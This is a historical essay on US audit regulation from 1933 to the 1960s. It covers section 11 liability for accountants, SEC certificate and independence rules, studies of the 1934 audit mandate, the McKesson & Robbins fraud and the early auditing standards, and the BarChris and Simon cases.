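Schedule A of the act listed 32 items for the registration statement. Item 25 was a balance sheet no more than 90 days old. If an independent accountant had not certified it, the company had to add a certified one no more than a year old. Item 26 was a certified statement of profit and loss for each of the last three fiscal years. A company that closed its books every 31 December and filed on 1 October 1935 could therefore supply an unaudited balance sheet for 31 July 1935, an audited one for 31 December 1934, and audited profits for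 1932, 1933 and 1934. It also had to bring the profit figures up to date, because more than six months had passed since its last year-end. Item 27 applied similar requirements to any business the company planned to buy with the money it raised.

The act did not define "independent" or "certified", and it did not describe any audit procedures. Section 19 let the Commission prescribe accounting methods in some detail, including how companies valued assets and calculated depreciation, but it listed no comparable powers over how auditors checked the results.

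The Commission did not vouch for the figures either. Under section 23, letting a registration take effect did not mean the Commission had found the statement accurate, and it was illegal to tell a buyer otherwise. The accountant was normally the only outsider who signed the accounts. Congress kept one part of a different system in section 8, which let the Commission, when investigating a doubtful filing, demand a balance sheet certified by an accountant it had approved.

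### Who paid for a false statement

Section 11 let investors sue if any part of the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out a material fact that it needed. The lawyer Gordon, addressing accountants in October 1933, took "material" to mean likely to affect how a reasonable person would deal in the security. Investors could sue the company, the officers who signed the statement, every director, the underwriters, and any accountant, engineer or appraiser who had agreed in writing to be named as having certified part of it. The accountant was liable only for the part he had certified.

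An investor who sued an accountant had to prove that he had acquired the security, that the certified accounts contained a material error or omission, and that the accountant had consented to the use of his name. He did not have to show that he had hired the accountant, relied on the accounts or even read them. He could sue even if he had bought his shares from another investor years after the original sale. The accountant could defeat the claim by proving that the investor had known of the error when he bought.

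Otherwise the accountant's main defence was to prove that he had investigated reasonably, and that he had reasonable ground to believe the accounts were true and did believe it. The company had no such defence. Gordon warned his audience that an accountant could call colleagues to testify that his work followed the profession's customs, but a judge or jury would decide whether it was reasonable. The 1933 act set the standard at the care required of a fiduciary, someone who looks after another person's property. Gordon advised accountants to work as though they were auditing funds they held in trust for a widow or child.

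Directors had to show that they had investigated the uncertified parts of the document, but they needed only a reasonable ground for believing the parts that an expert had certified, such as the accounts. An auditor's certificate therefore protected directors as well as investors, which gave directors their own reason to want one from a reputable firm.

### A section 11 claim in figures

Gordon gave the example of a company that sells $1,000,000 of stock at $100 a share. Its certified balance sheet omits $100,000 of debts, so the shares are really worth about $90. Business then worsens, and the price falls to $10.

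Suppose the missing debts were a bank loan, and the accountant never wrote to the bank. One investor bought ten shares for $1,000 and still holds them. She proves that she bought them and that the loan was left out. The accountant replies that he examined the ledger, but the jury decides that a reasonable investigation would have included a letter to the bank, so his defence fails.

Under the 1933 act, the investor returns her shares and gets her $1,000 back, plus interest and minus any dividends. The accountant is left with ten shares worth $100 in total, so he loses $900 over an error that cost her about $100.

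Congress changed this formula in 1934. The investor now keeps her shares and claims $900, the difference between the $1,000 she paid and what the shares are worth when she sues. The accountant can reduce that amount by proving that part of the loss had other causes. If he shows that $800 of it came from bad business conditions, he pays $100.

| Rule | Accountant's net cost for ten shares | Net cost for the whole issue |
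|---|---|---|
| *Ultramares*, careless but not fraudulent | $0 | $0 |
| Section 11 as passed in 1933 | $900 | $900,000 |
| Section 11 after the 1934 amendments | $100 | $100,000 |

These figures ignore interest and dividends, and the last column assumes that every original buyer sues and that nobody else pays a share. The defendants were jointly liable, so an investor could collect the full sum from any one of them, and that defendant could then usually seek contributions from the others.

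Felix Frankfurter had defended the harsher formula in *Fortune* magazine. Gordon quotes his argument that nobody could in practice separate the loss caused by a false statement from losses with other causes, and that making the injured investor try would be unfair. The amendment partly accommodated this argument by placing the burden of proof on the defendant. An accountant who could not show what had caused the fall still owed the whole $900.

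The original wording may also have created a much larger risk. Gordon imagined a share first sold at $100, which a later investor bought for $200 and resold for $100. Read literally, the act might have let a new investor claim $100 each time the share rose and fell this way. He thought courts would probably reject this reading. The 1934 formula removed the problem by ignoring anything an investor paid above the original offering price.

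Several other amendments helped defendants. Investors now had to sue within one year of discovering the error instead of two, and within three years at most instead of ten. Once the company had published a later earnings statement covering at least 12 months, new buyers had to prove that they had relied on the registration statement, though not that they had read it. A court could make the losing side pay the winner's legal costs if the loser's case had no merit.

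Congress also replaced the fiduciary standard with the care expected of "a prudent man in the management of his own property". This may have been a smaller concession than it sounded. Gordon had quoted a draft restatement of trust law that defined a trustee's duty in almost the same words, though the draft added that a trustee with special skill must use that skill. Judges did not explain in detail what a reasonable investigation by an accountant involved until the *BarChris* case of 1968.

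### How far the act reversed *Ultramares*

Cardozo had said that only legislation should make auditors liable to strangers for ordinary carelessness. William O. Douglas and George Bates wrote in 1933 that Congress had now made this change. In a passage Wiesen quotes, they said the act measured an accountant's duty "by his service to investors" instead of by his relations with his employer. Section 11 went further than the lender in *Ultramares* had asked. That lender had relied on the certificate and proved carelessness to a jury. Under section 11, the investor did not have to prove reliance or carelessness, and the accountant had to prove that he had been careful.

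But the reversal covered only people who bought registered securities. Ultramares Corporation had made loans, relying on a balance sheet that no company had filed, so section 11 would not have helped it even if it had sued over those loans in 1935.

Annual reports carried weaker liability. Section 18 of the 1934 act let investors sue over false statements in them, but an investor had to show that he had relied on the statement and that it had affected the price he paid or received. A defendant could avoid liability by proving he had acted in good faith and had not known the statement was false. A careless but honest auditor therefore risked far more over a registration statement than over the same company's next annual report.

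### Annual reports under the 1934 act

Under section 12(b) of the 1934 act, a company applying to have its securities traded on a national exchange had to include balance sheets and profit and loss statements for up to three years, "certified if required by the rules and regulations of the Commission". Section 13(a)(2) applied the same condition to annual reports.

George O. May got one of the two changes he had asked for. The final text provided for certification of annual reports but not quarterly ones. However, section 13(b) still let the SEC prescribe accounting methods.

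The SEC used its discretion quickly. Bourveau and colleagues cite a release showing that it required audits of annual reports by 21 December 1934. The SEC did not require them for railways, and section 13 did not reach companies whose shares traded only over the counter (directly between dealers instead of on an exchange). The present text of section 12(b), *15 USC 78l*, still has the words "certified if required", although the auditor must now be a registered public accounting firm.

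### From "true" to an opinion

The first rule on accountants' certificates followed the wording of section 11. It required an accountant to declare that after reasonable investigation he had reasonable grounds to believe, and did believe, "that the statements therein are true". Blough (1937), the SEC's chief accountant, quoted the rule and its replacement in *Accountants' Certificates*.

In January 1934 the American Institute of Accountants and the New York Stock Exchange published a model report they had developed jointly. The SEC later replaced its first rule with one based largely on this model. The new rule required the accountant to describe the scope of the audit and give an opinion on the financial statements and on the accounting principles and procedures behind them, and it no longer used the word "true". Carter and May had told Congress that accounts were a matter of opinion, and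 within a few years the SEC's rule reflected that view. Section 11 did not change, so an accountant who had signed only an opinion would still have to prove in court that he had reasonably believed the accounts were true.

The new rule also left audit procedures to the profession. Auditors could not omit "any procedure which independent public accountants would ordinarily employ" in a regular annual audit. Some accountants complained to Blough that the phrase had no definite meaning. He replied that the profession had well-established requirements, and pointed to a bulletin from the Institute, *Examination of Financial Statements*.

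This rule was weak because it required only what accountants ordinarily did, so it did not push them to add letters to customers or supervision of the stock count, which they still often left out. James Hall, who spoke after Gordon at the 1933 meeting, thought the new liability might force accountants to oversee the count, though he expected some clients to object to the expense.

Registration did mean more work in other ways. A practitioner quoted in *Practice Under Securities Acts* reported that an examination for a registration statement took at least twice as long as a regular annual audit had before. The practitioner blamed having to check the endless explanatory detail that companies supplied for fear of leaving out a material fact.

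### Independence and accounting principles

The Commission's early rules also defined independence, which Congress had not done. Under the 1933 rules, an accountant was not independent of a company if he had any financial interest in it or was its director, officer or employee. The SEC later limited the first ban to a "substantial" interest. In a 1937 release, it said that a shareholding disqualified an accountant if it was significant compared with the company's capital or his own fortune. These rules covered only shareholdings and jobs, so an accountant could still depend heavily on a client's fees.

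The SEC could write its own accounting rules but mostly waited for accountants to agree among themselves. Blough admitted that they often did not. Respected practitioners followed contradictory methods, and his staff had to decide on filings before they had time for research. In many cases he believed a company's method was wrong but accepted full disclosure of it instead of demanding new figures. He insisted on a correction only when the company had broken an undisputed principle.

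*Accounting Series Release No. 4*, which the SEC issued in April 1938, made this practice stricter. If a company's accounting lacked "substantial authoritative support", the SEC would presume the statements misleading, even if footnotes disclosed the accounting. If the SEC disagreed with a method that did have such support, disclosure would be enough, unless the SEC had already published a contrary view.

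The release forced companies to correct more of their errors, but it also gave the accounting profession a large role in deciding what counted as an error. Support for an accounting method could come from textbooks, common practice or the Institute, whose committee on accounting procedure began publishing bulletins in 1939. The SEC kept a veto but left most of the drafting of accounting standards to private accountants.

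### Whose accounts they were

Blough regarded the financial statements and their footnotes as the company's, and the certificate as the accountant's. A company therefore could not add a footnote saying that its depreciation charge was too small, since it would be disputing its own figures. If the accountant thought the charge too small and could not persuade the company to change it, he had to say so in his certificate or withdraw.

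The SEC stated most firmly in its 1939 decision on Interstate Hosiery Mills that management was primarily responsible for the accuracy of a company's filings. Hiring independent accountants, however reputable, to check those filings did not relieve management of that responsibility.

Blough understood that in practice, the accountant drew up the statements himself in a very large proportion of audits and strongly influenced their final form. Blough saw an advantage in this, because an accountant drafting the figures could press the company to correct bad practices before the figures were published. But the accountant was also partly checking his own work, which made him a less detached judge of it.

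### How many companies the mandate reached

To test what the requirement changed, Bourveau and colleagues collected old annual reports from two archives and used software to find and read the auditors' statements in them. Their 2021 version covers 1,528 public companies and 124 auditors up to 1940. Of these companies, 91 per cent traded on exchanges, including 56 per cent on the New York Stock Exchange, and the rest traded over the counter. The version published in *The Accounting Review* in 2025 has a slightly different sample of 1,517 companies, 118 audit firms and more than 16,000 reports, according to ESSEC Knowledge's *What the ESG field can learn from the evolution of public company audits*, a summary from the business school of one of the researchers.

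In the 2021 version, fewer than 30 per cent of companies had an auditor in 1900, and about 80 per cent did in 1933. According to ESSEC Knowledge, almost 90 per cent did by 1940. Rates were higher on the New York Stock Exchange, at 82 per cent in 1926 and 94 per cent by the time of the hearings on the 1934 act.

The law raised the average audit rate by an estimated 4.3 to 6.0 percentage points, after allowing for the existing upward trend. The rate averaged 71.5 per cent in the years before 1934 and was about 15.6 points higher afterwards, but it had been climbing for decades, so a simple comparison exaggerates the law's effect.

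They then compared companies that had to obtain audits under the new rule with companies that did not. Suppose the audit rate rises from 75 to 90 per cent among exchange companies and from 60 to 69 per cent among over-the-counter companies. The over-the-counter companies gained nine points without a mandate, so this method, which economists call difference-in-differences, attributes only six of the exchange companies' 15 points to the mandate.

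| Companies under the new mandate | Comparison group | Estimated effect on audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange-traded | Over-the-counter | 5.7 points |
| Exchange-traded, outside transport | Transport companies | 7.9 points |
| On other exchanges | On the New York Stock Exchange | 3.4 points |

None of the three estimates was statistically significant, so chance could explain them. The finding that the mandate added at most about 8 points comes from the largest estimate. The effect was a little larger by value, because some of the companies that had gone without audits were big. The audited share of the market's total value rose by about 10 per cent after 1934.

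The comparison with over-the-counter companies is imperfect. Bourveau and colleagues describe the 1933 act as applying to companies on exchanges, but section 5 covered public sales of new securities wherever they traded afterwards, so some over-the-counter companies must have needed certified accounts too. This is less of a problem for annual audits, which came from the 1934 act.

### Longer statements and the same auditors

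The typical audit statement became about 50 per cent longer around 1934. Auditors also continued to move towards giving opinions on accounting practice, and their wording grew more alike. But both of these changes had begun before the SEC existed, and they also appeared among over-the-counter companies. The researchers attribute them mainly to the Institute and the New York Stock Exchange, and think the SEC may have sped them up.

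There is little sign that auditors did more work on annual reports. The time between a company's year-end and the auditor's signature did not clearly change, and the number of certified public accountants per public company did not rise faster than before. The practitioner's report of doubled hours is consistent with this, because it concerned registration statements. Still, the signature date is a crude measure of effort, since a firm could put more staff on an audit and finish on the same day.

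Companies' choices of auditor give some evidence on whether they needed a law to choose well. They tended to pick firms with many clients and little dependence on any one of them, traits that DeAngelo links to independence. They also preferred firms that were nearby and knew their industry. These qualities mattered at least as much before 1934 as after. The preference for firms with many clients is weaker evidence, though, because such firms are by definition the ones many companies chose.

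### Share values and trading

Bourveau and colleagues also looked for benefits to investors in the seven years before the SEC's creation and the seven years after. They divided the companies into three groups. Voluntary adopters already had audits, mandatory adopters obtained one only when the SEC required it, and never adopters had none during this period, because the rule did not apply to them or they ignored it.

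For each group, the researchers measured market value and liquidity, which is how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price. Signs of poor liquidity included days when nobody traded the share or its price did not change.

Before 1934, companies that had voluntarily adopted audits had the most liquid shares. Companies that never adopted them had the least liquid shares, although they were larger, were more profitable and paid dividends more often. This is consistent with audits helping companies attract investors, but it isn't proof. A large company that could finance itself, and whose shareholders wanted to keep their shares for the dividends, would have had little need for an auditor or an active market.

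After 1934, shares became easier to trade for both mandatory adopters and voluntary adopters, although the audit requirement had changed nothing for the voluntary group. The difference between the two groups did not change significantly in market value or liquidity. Compared with never adopters, mandatory adopters showed only weak signs of better liquidity.

This method cannot detect a benefit that everyone shared. Suppose the mandate made investors trust all audited accounts more, and every audited share gained $2. Mandatory and voluntary adopters would gain the same amount, so the measured effect would be zero. Auditing's supporters argue that it is a public good, so they would expect this kind of benefit.

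Bourveau and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think a shared benefit is unlikely, because they expect an audit to help the company that buys it more than it helps others, and because only a small part of the market had to adopt one. They also compared all exchange-traded companies with over-the-counter ones. Liquidity improved slightly more on average for the exchange-traded companies, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers gave larger companies more weight.

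These are reasonable grounds for doubting a large benefit, but not for ruling one out. Greater trust in listed shares might have spread to over-the-counter shares, since the same investors could buy both. A modest effect may also fail to reach statistical significance, particularly when prices swing as violently as they did in the 1930s.

### Disclosure and auditing as separate causes

The comparison between voluntary and mandatory adopters comes closest to isolating the effect of the audit. Both groups faced the SEC, its disclosure rules and the threat of penalties, and the main difference was that one group also had to hire an auditor. But companies that had avoided auditors may also have published less, so the measured difference could include some of the effect of disclosure.

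The economist George Benston tested the effects of the 1934 act in papers from 1969 and 1973. He compared companies that the act forced to publish their sales with companies that had already published them, and found no measurable benefit to investors from the new disclosure. Bourveau and colleagues place his work among several studies that found the SEC had little effect on disclosure, fraud or trust.

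Some scholars defended the SEC. The legal historian Joel Seligman argued in 1983 that the record of fraud and concealment before the acts showed why companies had to disclose. Merritt Fox, a law professor, argued in 1999 that companies left to themselves publish too little, because some of what they reveal helps competitors. Fox's argument identifies a gap in Benston's method that also affects the comparison of audited companies. If one company's figures help investors value its rivals, the rivals gain too, and comparing the companies does not reveal that shared gain. Benston's test was also narrow, because a company that already published its profits was adding only one more figure.

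The most direct evidence on the other side is Oliver Binz and John Graham's 2022 study of the 1934 act. According to Bourveau and colleagues, Binz and Graham had better data than earlier researchers and also used a difference-in-differences design. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the SEC was created. Investors seem to have treated the announcements as more informative than before.

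This result is consistent with the others, because investors may learn more from a profit figure without the company becoming more valuable or its shares easier to trade. But the stronger reaction could have come from fuller disclosure, auditors, the fear of penalties or all three, so it is evidence for the 1934 act as a whole and not for compulsory audits in particular.

None of these comparisons measures whether section 11 made auditors more careful. That effect would have appeared mostly among companies that already had auditors, and in mistakes that investors never saw. The studies also cover years when the SEC required audits but hardly intervened in how auditors did them. That began to change only after the McKesson & Robbins fraud came to light in December 1938.

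## McKesson and Robbins and the first auditing standards, 1938 to 1948

In 1938 an auditor could certify the accounts of a listed company without seeing any of its inventory or writing to any of its customers. The SEC required only the procedures that accountants ordinarily used, and accountants usually treated these two steps as optional, taking them by arrangement with the client or when a case seemed to need them. William Werntz, Blough's successor as the SEC's chief accountant, told a meeting of accountants in *What Is Expected of the Independent Auditor* (1939) that the rules "say nothing as to what the auditor must do".

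The SEC also seldom learned how an audit had gone. Since 1935 it had required auditors' certificates to describe the scope of the work, but Werntz admitted that this had not given the SEC the information it wanted. His staff usually heard about a bad audit only after the damage was done.

### A drug business on paper

McKesson & Robbins was an old drug company whose shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange. Price Waterhouse certified its accounts for 1937, which showed more than $87 million of assets. About $19 million of those assets did not exist: $10 million of inventory, $9 million owed by customers and $75,000 of cash. The SEC reported these findings in December 1940 in Accounting Series Release 19, reprinted in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968).

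The company's president called himself F. Donald Coster, and his *Who's Who* entry listed two degrees from Heidelberg. He was really Philip Musica, whose career Time magazine pieced together in December 1938. In 1909 a court convicted him of bribing customs weighers to understate his cheese imports. He then borrowed nearly $1 million on invoices from the foreign offices of a human-hair business. The business had no legitimate offices abroad and very little hair, and Musica pleaded guilty to grand larceny. He disappeared in 1920. In 1923 he was making hair tonic as Coster, and in 1926 he borrowed $1 million to buy McKesson & Robbins.

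Three of his brothers helped him, all under false names. George was the assistant treasurer, and Robert ran shipping and warehousing at the company's offices in Bridgeport, Connecticut. Arthur worked outside the company, managing the dummy firms it claimed to trade with.

The invented business was a foreign trade in crude drugs. From 1935 McKesson's books showed purchases from five Canadian suppliers. The suppliers supposedly kept the drugs in their own warehouses until a sales agent, W. W. Smith & Company, sold them abroad and had them shipped directly to the customers. A Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company, supposedly paid the suppliers and collected from the customers. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were all imaginary or fronts. The customers were real foreign companies that had done no such business with McKesson.

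Suppose the books show McKesson buying camphor for $90 and selling it for $100. The $90 of inventory becomes a $100 debt owed by a customer, and McKesson reports a $10 profit. Manning then reports that it has collected the $100 and spent it all on more camphor. The books now show $100 of camphor instead of $90, but no money has reached the company. Each round adds another false profit to the assets. In 1937 the brothers recorded $18.2 million of fictitious sales and $1.8 million of gross profit, and by the time the fraud came to light, the false assets had reached about $21 million.

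Earlier versions of the scheme had used real money. McKesson paid cash to dummy suppliers and later recorded most of it as payments from customers. Over the years, $24.8 million left the company this way, and all but $2.9 million came back.

### What Price Waterhouse checked

Price Waterhouse audited Coster's companies for 14 years. When it accepted the work in 1924, it agreed not to inspect the inventory or write to debtors (Baxter, *McKesson & Robbins*, 1999). Coster or his comptroller appointed the firm each year by letter, and most of the directors had no part in arranging the audit.

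The auditors did a great deal of other work, which the American Institute of Accountants (1939) described in a confidential summary for members, based on testimony to the SEC. They checked the inventory lists against the company's running stock records, and the prices against purchase invoices and trade journals. From 1935 they also received letters from the five suppliers confirming how much stock each one held. They checked more than 700 balances supposedly owed by crude-drug customers against invoices and shipping notices, and against Manning's statements, which showed customers paying soon after the year-end. The letters, invoices, notices and statements were all false or forged.

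The auditors raised the idea of writing to customers, but Coster asked them not to. They thought it unnecessary anyway, because the accounts were in excellent condition and W. W. Smith had guaranteed McKesson against losses of up to $900,000, only a tenth of the false debts. The trade had also never produced a bad debt, which should have made the auditors more curious. When the story broke, one Price Waterhouse man said of the crude-drug department, "Why, that's the best-run department in the business," according to Time's *Price, Water-house Pays*.

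The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours. The SEC found that the auditors spent about 97 per cent of their time on the legitimate parts of the company, which held roughly 70 per cent of the reported assets. If the 97 per cent figure applies to all 21,000 hours, the auditors spent about 630 hours on the two units with the false assets.

### How the scheme came to light

McKesson's treasurer, Julian Thompson, uncovered the fraud in late 1938, as Time reported that December, after he checked the company's insurance and noticed that it did not cover the crude drugs. Coster told him that W. W. Smith handled the insurance, and several reports in the company's files, attributed to the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, described Smith as a large trading company. Thompson took the reports to the agency, which told him they were forgeries. He then found that the supposed warehouses were only addresses, one of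 them a stenographer's, and that Manning's Montreal staff consisted of one secretary.

The stock exchange suspended trading in McKesson's securities in December. The company's shares fell from $7.50 to $1.25 in trading between dealers. Investigators matched Coster's fingerprints to Musica's, and he shot himself as marshals arrived at his house. According to Time's summary of the court trustee's report, the rest of the business was sound enough to make an operating profit in the first five months of 1939.

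Thompson had broken the case by asking an outside firm whether a document was genuine, and the auditors could have done the same.

### The SEC's verdict on the audit

The SEC heard 46 witnesses between January and April 1939. It concluded that Price Waterhouse had substantially done what the profession considered mandatory, but without enough vigilance or curiosity. The firm had more staff per partner than comparable firms and relied more on temporary workers. The SEC also concluded that inspecting the inventory and writing to customers would have exposed the false assets.

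Price Waterhouse replied that an ordinary audit could not be expected to uncover a conspiracy led by a company's own president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of guarding against them. The SEC agreed that checking every transaction would have been pointless, since the auditors would only have examined more forged documents. But it insisted that discovering gross overstatements was "a major purpose" of an audit, whoever had caused them.

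The SEC's case is very strong for the years before 1935, when the drugs were supposed to be in the Bridgeport plant and a visitor could have looked for them. The case is harder to make for the later years, because the auditors wrote to the suppliers who supposedly held the goods, and the suppliers' forged replies confirmed everything. In a letter excerpted in the American Institute of Accountants' *Members' Comments on the McKesson & Robbins Case* (1939), one New York accountant pointed out that anyone could rent an impressive-sounding business address for $2 a month. A reply is evidence only if the auditor knows who sent it, so it would have been a better test to write to the foreign customers, which were real companies with no reason to confirm debts they did not owe.

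### The profession's new procedures

The publicity had "shocked the accountancy profession into breathlessness", according to a February 1939 editorial in the *Journal of Accountancy*, quoted in Henselmann and Hofmann's *McKesson & Robbins (1938)*. An Ohio accountant warned the Institute that independent auditing would be finished if the SEC began examining listed companies itself. A New York member, who had once found the idea of SEC regulation abhorrent, was now inclined to favour it.

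The council of the American Institute of Accountants adopted new procedures on 9 May 1939, two weeks after the SEC's hearings ended. Members approved a revised version in September. This version, titled *Extensions of Auditing Procedure*, became the first of the Institute's *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948).

Where inventory was a material part of the accounts, the auditor now had to attend the count and satisfy himself that the company was doing it properly. Where customers' debts were a significant share of the assets, he had to write to at least some of the debtors. Both duties applied "wherever practicable and reasonable". If an outside warehouse held the goods, a written confirmation was enough, but for large amounts the auditor also had to make further inquiries. These inquiries addressed the gap Musica had used after 1935.

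The September revision weakened the May version. The council had first wanted auditors to tell readers whenever they omitted the new steps. Under the final text, an auditor did not have to disclose an omission if he judged the step impracticable and satisfied himself in some other way. The Institute's committee also maintained that existing methods had proved sufficient "with very few exceptions".

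The committee was stricter when it applied the new procedures to particular cases. In December 1939 it considered a company that wanted its auditors to examine only the records at head office. Inventory and customers' debts made up about a third of the company's assets, and most of both were at its branches. The committee ruled that the auditors should not give an opinion, even one that stated the limits of their work.

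Two months later it ruled that department stores and other retailers could not skip the new steps on the grounds that they had too many customers. It did let them use a cheaper letter, which asked customers to reply only if the balance was wrong. This is a reasonable way to catch errors in thousands of real accounts, but it is weak against invented ones, because there is no customer to report that the balance is wrong.

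### The SEC's recommendations and the new certificate

In its December 1940 release the SEC turned to the question of who chose the auditor. It recommended that:

- stockholders elect the auditor each year at the annual meeting;
- a committee of directors who were not company officers nominate the auditor and arrange the details of the work;
- the auditor address the certificate to stockholders and send any other reports to every director;
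- the auditor attend the stockholders' meeting, answer questions, and say whether the company had provided everything he needed;
- an auditor who left before finishing explain why in a report that the company would send to all stockholders.

Under this programme, the company would still have paid the auditor, but a president like Coster could no longer have hired the firm and set the scope of its work by letter.

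The SEC decided not to write its own detailed rules for audits. The profession had already adopted the most important steps, and the SEC thought different kinds of company might need different treatment. It also expected its recommendations on certificates and the election of auditors to keep standards up. It left open the possibility of writing rules later if experience proved it wrong.

From 1 March 1941 an auditor had to name in his certificate any normal procedure he had omitted for a significant item and give the reason. He also had to state whether the audit followed "generally accepted auditing standards applicable in the circumstances", and whether he had left out anything he considered necessary. When the SEC announced the rule, it distinguished standards from procedures. A procedure is a step, such as writing to customers. Standards also cover the competence and training of the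 people who carry it out. For example, an auditor who writes to 50 customers and ignores three strange replies has completed the procedure but has not met the standard.

Accountants disliked having to state as a fact that an audit had followed generally accepted auditing standards. The *Memorandum for American Institute of Accountants* (1941) warned that if other accountants testified that an auditor had missed an applicable procedure, a court might hold him liable however reasonable his judgement had been. It proposed wording the statement as the accountant's opinion. The SEC kept it as a statement of fact, but removed the words "if any" from its draft's reference to generally accepted auditing standards.

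Those words had been accurate, because nobody had yet written down a general set of auditing standards. For more than six years, auditors told investors they had complied with standards that investors could not look up. The Institute published a tentative statement of the standards in 1947, and its members approved them in 1948. As later reproduced by the GAO, the federal government's audit agency, the first two called for adequate training and proficiency and for "an independence in mental attitude". Another called for enough evidence, from inspection, observation, inquiry and confirmation, to support the auditor's opinion.

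### Whether the profession had repaired itself

The profession made both missing steps normal practice 19 months before the SEC published its findings, and defenders of self-regulation can cite that speed. Baxter credits the case with ensuring that auditors now make some check of inventory and debtors. But accountants had known about both steps since at least 1917 and made them standard only when a federal agency was questioning them in public. The episode is good evidence that a profession can write useful rules under threat, and much weaker evidence that it will do so unprompted.

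Critics can reply that the SEC found the profession's accepted practice inadequate and then let the profession decide what that practice should be. The phrase "practicable and reasonable" shows the risk, since it let auditors decide when their new duties applied. But rules written by the SEC would not necessarily have worked better. Musica's forgeries would have satisfied a 1937 rule that required a letter from whoever held the inventory.

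The stronger criticism is that the SEC's 1941 rule did not require stockholders to elect auditors. The SEC had justified leaving procedures to accountants partly by saying that stockholders would elect auditors and so make them more independent of management. The rule also did not require any of the other four changes to the auditor's relations with the company. The Institute had noted in 1939 that some companies let directors or stockholders choose the auditor, but its only suggestion on the subject was that companies appoint auditors early in the year. The certificate could still be addressed to the directors.

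Robert Healy, by then an SEC commissioner, had wanted every certificate to list exactly what the auditor had and had not done. The SEC's staff opposed this, and the final rule required auditors to list only the normal procedures they had omitted. Private accountants went on writing the auditing standards for public companies until Congress created the PCAOB in 2002.

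## From checking accounts to checking controls, 1964 to 1995

After McKesson & Robbins, auditors had to attend stock counts and write to customers, but nobody had to report on whether a company's bookkeeping procedures were adequate. Many over-the-counter companies still escaped the SEC's continuing reporting rules. According to Wexler's *History of the Securities and Exchange Commission* (1975), the rules applied to these companies only if they had sold substantial amounts of securities under the 1933 act.

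### Over-the-counter companies and the 1964 amendments

Congress closed much of this gap with the Securities Acts Amendments of 1964, which covered large companies whose shares traded over the counter. Seligman (2002), in *No One Can Serve Two Masters*, gives the size test as $1 million of assets and 500 shareholders, though the amendments at first applied only to companies with at least 750 shareholders. These companies had to file annual reports with audited accounts. They also had to follow rules that had applied only to exchange-listed companies, on how management asked shareholders for their votes and on share trading by directors, officers and large shareholders.

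The best evidence on the amendments comes from *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006), which compared the share returns of newly covered companies with those of listed companies, whose duties had not changed, and adjusted for the usual factors that move share prices. Between the first proposal and the date the amendments took effect, the most affected companies beat the listed ones by 11.5 to 22.1 per cent. In the weeks around a company's announcement that it had begun to comply, its shares gained about 3.5 per cent.

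These benefits are much larger than those Bourveau and colleagues found for the audit requirement of the 1930s, but they cannot be credited to audits. The affected companies became subject to audited accounts, regular reports, voting rules and insider-trading rules as a single package, so no group of companies received the audit requirement alone. Some of them had probably hired auditors already. Part of the gain may also have been a transfer from insiders, who could no longer profit so easily at other shareholders' expense, and Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how large that part was. Their study is good evidence that investors valued the package.

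### *BarChris* and the questions an auditor must ask

In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (1968), the Southern District of New York gave the first detailed account of the reasonable investigation that section 11 of the 1933 act required of auditors. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in May 1961 and was in bankruptcy proceedings by late 1962. Sixty-five buyers eventually joined a suit against its directors, underwriters and auditors.

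The accounting firm Peat, Marwick had given most of the audit to a man of about thirty named Berardi, who was not yet a certified public accountant and had never run an audit. His worst mistake was to count a bowling alley called Heavenly Lanes as sold, as BarChris had recorded it, when BarChris still owned it and ran it as Capitol Lanes. He saw records of Capitol paying rent and insuring its contents but never worked out that the two were the same place. A ledger card for the job bore both names, but he had taken his figures from a different record. The judge thought the question "a rather close one" and decided it against Peat, Marwick because the act put the burden of proof on the auditor.

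The judge excused other errors. Berardi had confirmed BarChris's cash with its bank, but a finance company had returned part of the money only temporarily, on conditions Berardi had no reason to suspect. An auditor could therefore make a reasonable investigation and still miss a falsehood.

Peat, Marwick did worst on its follow-up review. Section 11 tests what an auditor believed on the day the registration took effect, so the firm had to check whether anything important had changed since the end of 1960. Its written programme for this was sound, but Berardi spent only 20½ hours on the review and skipped some steps. He read the board's minutes without learning that the company had an executive committee. He accepted an assurance that the company was having "some temporary difficulty" with cash, when it was holding back cheques because it had no money to cover them.

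The judge said he held accountants only to their own profession's standard, and that Berardi had fallen below it by being "too easily satisfied with glib answers". Underwriters and lawyers had made the same mistake of asking questions without checking the answers. *Recent Developments Under Securities Regulations in the United States*, an article in the Alberta Law Review, reported that the decision led advisers to examine their client companies more thoroughly, which made raising money more expensive.

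### Whether professional standards are a complete defence

*BarChris* left open what would happen to auditors when fellow accountants testified that the auditors had followed the profession's standards. Friendly (1969) answered that question for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Simon*, a criminal case.

Harold Roth was president of Continental Vending Machine Corporation and also ran an affiliate, Valley Commercial Corporation. Continental lent money to Valley, which lent it to Roth for his dealings in the stock market. Valley owed Continental about $398,000 in September 1960 and more than $3.5 million two years later. Before Continental's auditors, Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery, signed the 1962 accounts, they learned that Valley could not repay Continental because Roth could not repay Valley. They agreed to certify the accounts if Roth put up securities as collateral.

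According to a footnote, the collateral was worth more than what Valley owed Continental, minus what Continental owed Valley. By then Valley owed $3.9 million and Continental owed about $1 million. The difference was $2.9 million, and the auditors valued the collateral at just over that, $2,978,000. But Continental's debt should not have been subtracted, because Valley had already pledged Continental's notes to two banks, and Continental would have to pay the banks whatever Valley did. The collateral was therefore worth about $900,000 less than the full $3.9 million Valley owed.

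About 80 per cent of the collateral consisted of Continental's own shares and bonds, which would lose their value just when Continental needed the money. Ten days after the auditors valued it, the collateral was worth $395,000. The footnote did not describe the securities or mention that the money had gone to Roth.

A jury convicted two partners and a senior associate of conspiracy and mail fraud, and the judge fined them a total of $17,000. Eight leading accountants had testified that, apart from the subtraction, the footnote met professional standards. The defendants wanted jurors told that they could convict only if the auditors had wilfully disregarded those standards. The judge instead told jurors that following the standards was strong evidence of good faith, but "not necessarily conclusive".

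Friendly agreed, because the experts had cited no specific rule allowing the omissions, only the auditor's duty to make an honest judgement. He also reasoned that ordinary standards assume a company is honestly run. An auditor who knows the president is looting the company can no longer rely on that assumption and must normally disclose what he knows.

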